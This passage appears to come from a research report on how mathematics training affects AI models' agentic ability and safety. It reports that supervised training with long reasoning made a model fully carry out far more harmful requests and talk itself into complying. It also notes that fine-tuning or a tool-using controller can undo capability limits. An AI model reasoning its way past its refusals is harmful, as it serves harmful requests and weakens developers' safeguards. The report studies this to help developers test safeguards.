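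A developer can also withhold practice with tools during training. This should make the model a worse agent, since that practice seems to explain much of the gain on agentic tests. But a model can catch up quickly, as Amazon's model did with web pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers fine-tuning highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Withholding practice therefore does little to stop anyone who can train the model from making it a better agent.

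A narrow model can also be part of a broad system. Prignano and colleagues envisage a controller that sends questions to many copies of Limite, reads their answers and combines the promising ones. If the controller is a general agent with access to tools, Limite's own inability to use tools doesn't matter for safety.

### Weaker refusals after mathematics training

Some permissions depend on the model's own behaviour, as when a developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. SFT on long mathematics solutions can undermine this, as Ren and colleagues found with HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. A GPT-4.1 judge rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only those rated 5, which fully carried out the request. They also searched the responses for signs that the model had talked itself into complying. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, in per cent:

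| | Requests fully carried out | Responses with self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| After SFT without long reasoning | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| After SFT with long reasoning | 53.7 | 67.3 |

The two training sets differed only in whether they included long reasoning. In the other two models tested, Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B, compliance also rose substantially after training with long reasoning and much less after training without it.

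It is less certain that self-justification causes the compliance. In versions of the model saved during training with long reasoning, the two measures correlated at 0.98, but both could have changed for some other reason as training went on. Training without long reasoning made self-justification nearly five times as common, yet compliance rose by only about 3 points.

RL did less damage to refusals in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, but refusals may still not survive training on mathematics alone, so a developer should test them again afterwards. Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data can also help with refusal training. Rathi and Radford found that models pretrained this way learned to refuse questions about the filtered subject better than an unfiltered model did.

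### A test that would settle more

The most useful missing experiment would measure long agentic tasks before and after training on mathematics alone. It could use SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench.

The choice of base model has reversed the direction of transfer before, so the experiment would need several. A reasonable set would include a pretrained and an instruction-trained model from each of two families, plus at least one model well above 32 billion parameters. From each base model, the researchers would make four copies:

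- one with no further training
- one trained by RL on mathematics, without tools
- one trained by RL on ordinary chat prompts for the same number of steps
- one trained by RL on the same mathematics, with rewards decided by coin toss.

The chat and coin-toss copies are controls for changes that don't depend on learning mathematics.

The experiment also needs a control for answer format. The researchers would briefly train every copy, including the untrained one, to write valid tool calls and end a task properly, using tasks too easy to teach anything else. They would test each copy before and after this format training. If the mathematics-trained copy leads only before it, the mathematics probably taught little beyond format. The researchers would also record invalid calls and responses cut off by the length limit separately from bad decisions.

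The tests would have to be large. With 500 tasks and success rates near 30%, the standard error of one score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 3 points, so a gain of less than 6 points could easily be chance. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this error somewhat, but the researchers should also repeat the training, because two runs on the same data can turn out differently.

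In the final stage, the researchers would briefly retrain each copy on 100, then 1,000, then 10,000 examples of agentic work that don't overlap with the tests, testing it after each amount. Limite would make a useful comparison, because its pretraining was mostly mathematical and Paradigma has released its parameters. If Limite needed far more examples than a general model of similar size to reach the same scores, that would be evidence that restricted pretraining had made its abilities narrow.

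Suppose the untrained copy completes 20% of the tasks and the mathematics-trained copy only 10%. If both reach 30% after 1,000 examples, the mathematics training changed the model's habits but left its abilities largely intact. If the mathematics-trained copy needs 10,000 examples to reach 30%, the training removed something that takes many examples to restore. If it needs only 100, the training made the model easier to turn into an agent, even though it completed fewer tasks at first.
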